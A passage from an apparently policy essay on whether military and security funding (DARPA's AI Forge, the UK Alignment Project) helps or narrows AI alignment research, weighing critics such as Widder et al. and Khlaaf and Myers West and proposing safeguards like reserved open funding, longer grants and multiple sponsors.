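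For AI safety, this evidence suggests that security money will first reach people who already work near a security topic. A robustness specialist can answer a military call with little change to their research, while a pure mathematician would have to change much more. The average grant from the UK's Alignment Project, about £450,000, is a small fraction of what Myers's scientists would have wanted for a 30 percent change. But his figures come from biomedical laboratories with expensive equipment and specialized staff, and a theorist may need less money to change direction.

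The UK institute's alignment team avoids some of this burden by restating its problems in terms of existing fields. A funder can reduce the burden further by having its own staff write the relevance statements, as IPTO's staff did, provided the researchers see them.

### The case for security funding

The first argument for security funding is that it brings money. Rosenblatt (2025), who runs the software company AE Studio, argued in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that Washington had begun to take advanced AI seriously after DeepSeek's rise and the announcement of Stargate, a huge American data-center project. Rosenblatt saw this as a chance to present alignment as something the military needs.

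The best reply is that a security purpose does not determine how much funding an institute gets. The British and American AI testing institutes both adopted a security purpose in 2025, but the British institute has a much larger budget.

The access that comes with defense funding may be worth more than the money. DARPA promises university teams the use of computers and models on the scale of those at leading AI companies, which few universities could afford. Security agencies also know things outsiders do not, such as how adversaries attack computer networks and which steps in making a weapon are hardest. Researchers without this knowledge may test for the wrong danger. Some alignment researchers also want their work used in government and military systems, and *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the program as a way to achieve this.

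But whoever grants access can withdraw it and can influence which questions people ask. This objection is strong where one agency or company holds the only copy of what a researcher needs, and weaker where several companies offer comparable models. DARPA brought eight leading AI companies to its planning workshop in January 2026, so its researchers may have some choice.

CNAS gives a reason to expect lasting political support for alignment. It argues that AI systems have so far been too weak for the armed forces to trust with important work, but that as they improve, lack of trust will limit their use instead, so demand for alignment will grow with the technology. However, the turnover at the American center suggests that support for a subject can last even when support for a particular institution does not.

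### The case against it

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024), Widder, Gururaja and Suchman make the fullest case that military money narrows research. They searched 7,187 documents from Defense Department calls for proposals between 2007 and 2023 and read selected ones closely. They found that even calls for "basic" research steered applicants toward military uses. For example, the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship was for "blue sky" research without specific applications, but it also required a relationship to "long-term national security needs". They argue that applicants learn to think as the department does, and that the word "basic" lets applicants avoid moral questions about the results.

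Critics raised a similar objection with the researchers behind *AICRAFT*, an alignment project with DARPA funding. The researchers replied that DARPA pays for it as category 6.1 research, which is fundamental science of the kind NSF supports. This fairly answers the charge that the project is weapons work. It is less reassuring about whether military funding narrows research, because in 1975 DARPA redirected its AI research toward military problems without moving it out of category 6.1. However, Widder and colleagues studied what the Defense Department asked for, so their evidence cannot show how much researchers changed their work.

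Military needs could also change what alignment means. CNAS notes that companies try to make their models helpful, honest and harmless, while national-security work sometimes requires secrecy, deception or force. A defense sponsor would want a model that deceives only with proper authority, and CNAS considers building one a much harder problem. Research on how to do so might help civilian systems follow complicated rules, but a civilian sponsor would probably not begin with that problem.

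In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over the decision of how much AI risk to accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only measure a risk, and the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West say these groups appeal to an arms race with China to justify lower standards than engineers apply to nuclear plants, in ways that are "opaque and unaccountable". They argue that terms such as "safety case" still carry authority even though they are now used with less rigor.

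The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that a military customer has its own reasons to be strict about reliability. CNAS notes that Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003, killing three people, and says that many security uses will allow little or no unreliability. But the Pentagon's willingness to accept imperfect alignment supports Khlaaf and Myers West. Their argument is also more about who sets the standards for deploying AI than about whether a security agency should pay for research. Publicly agreed limits on risk would address much of their concern without ending the funding.

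Researchers can sometimes publish work funded by the military. Widder and colleagues report that Carnegie Mellon's policy since 1988 has been to accept military funding for academic work only if researchers may publish, though it allows exceptions and has separate units for restricted projects. The policy suits interpretability and theory better than misuse tests, whose published results can help an attacker.

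Carnegie Mellon also illustrates the danger of dependence, since it gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department and can hardly refuse to follow when the department's priorities change. Defenders of the arrangement can argue that the main alternative is the AI industry, whose interests are just as narrow. That argument supports having more than one sponsor much better than it supports choosing the military.

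### What private laboratories change

Today's AI companies make the comparison with the 1970s unreliable. ARPA was then the field's main source of money, so a change of mind in one office could affect nearly every large laboratory. CNAS now describes companies competing for market share with hundreds of billions of dollars in value at stake. No government agency could stop AI research by withdrawing its grants, and a safety researcher who loses a grant can look for a job at a company. Universities also have to ask companies for access to the best models, whereas in the 1960s ARPA paid for the computers researchers needed.

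The military value of AI is also no longer in dispute. Heilmeier could be told that AI had done nothing for defense, but his successors have to decide how much authority to give AI systems that the armed forces are eager to use.

The most widely applied relevance test may now be commercial. Companies have a reason to work on alignment because customers will not give important tasks to a system they distrust. But CNAS argues that a company in a close race struggles to move scarce staff and computers to problems that may arise later, and that outsiders cannot easily judge whether it is doing enough. DARPA likewise justifies AI Forge by arguing that the problems it addresses receive too little attention because they lack an immediate commercial payoff.

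With private money available, public funders should ask whether companies would do the work anyway. ARIA canceled its machine-learning award because it expected that they would. By the same reasoning, public money does the most good where companies have little to gain, most clearly in theory that doesn't apply to any current system. Theory also remains the best fit for the comparison with McCarthy's group in 1975, because a team with no product and no military user has few other places to seek funding if its sponsor loses interest.

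### Protective rules

Reserving a share of funding for open work is the best-supported protection, although the evidence concerns firms. The Air Force aims to spend 80 percent of its small-business research budget on open topics. In 2022 Congress required each part of the Defense Department with a small-business research program to hold at least one open competition a year. This guarantee is weak because the one competition may be small. A rule for safety research should set aside a fixed amount of money or a percentage of the budget.

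A funder that reserves a share of its budget for open safety research should also define "open" for research groups, since firms applying for open Air Force funding still needed a likely customer. Without a definition, officials could call directed work open. Reviewers of the reserved share could judge scientific merit and the connection to safety without asking who will use the result.

Longer grant terms would help theory most. If the effect of a targeted grant fades after four or five years, a three-year program may bring people into a field without keeping them there. Longer terms also keep weak projects going, but a review halfway through can limit this if reviewers can stop a project for poor work but not for lacking a user.

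A civilian funder can take over a dropped project only if it has money ready. NSF seems to have taken over little of the AI research that Heilmeier wanted to hand to it. Delays also do damage. *Science, Interrupted*, a study of late grant renewals at the National Institutes of Health, found that the affected laboratories cut spending by more than 20 percent in an average month over two years, and by over 90 percent at the worst point. Most of the cut was to pay. A safety group could lose its staff during such a delay even if NSF eventually agreed to support it.

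The three agencies in AI Forge share one list of national-security priorities, so NSF's participation does not make it a backup funder for safety research that fails a relevance test. To be one, NSF would need a separate budget for safety research that the other agencies could not redirect. This protection is the least likely to appear soon, because the administration has repeatedly requested large cuts to NSF.

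Written criteria would prevent the kind of inconsistency that GAO found in 1970. DARPA has written down its priorities for AI Forge but plans to revise them every six months. They could go through six versions during a three-year project, so the criteria in force when the award was made should apply until the project ends.

Written rules can still be restrictive. All of ARPA's projects passed under its vague 1970 instructions, but a precise rule requiring a named military function would have stopped many of them. Theorists are better off with a sympathetic manager and a loose rule than with a clear rule that excludes them, at least until the manager leaves. The written rule that would help them most would state how many steps may lie between a result and its use, and require officials to give reasons when they reject a project.

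Having several sponsors protects researchers against all these failures. The study of late renewals supports this directly, since laboratories with other grants cut their payrolls less. Having several sponsors takes time, because each requires its own proposal and reports, and it works only when the sponsors judge by different standards, as those of the UK's Alignment Project may. A theorist with one grant from DARPA and another from a charity has more protection than one with three grants from agencies with the same priorities.
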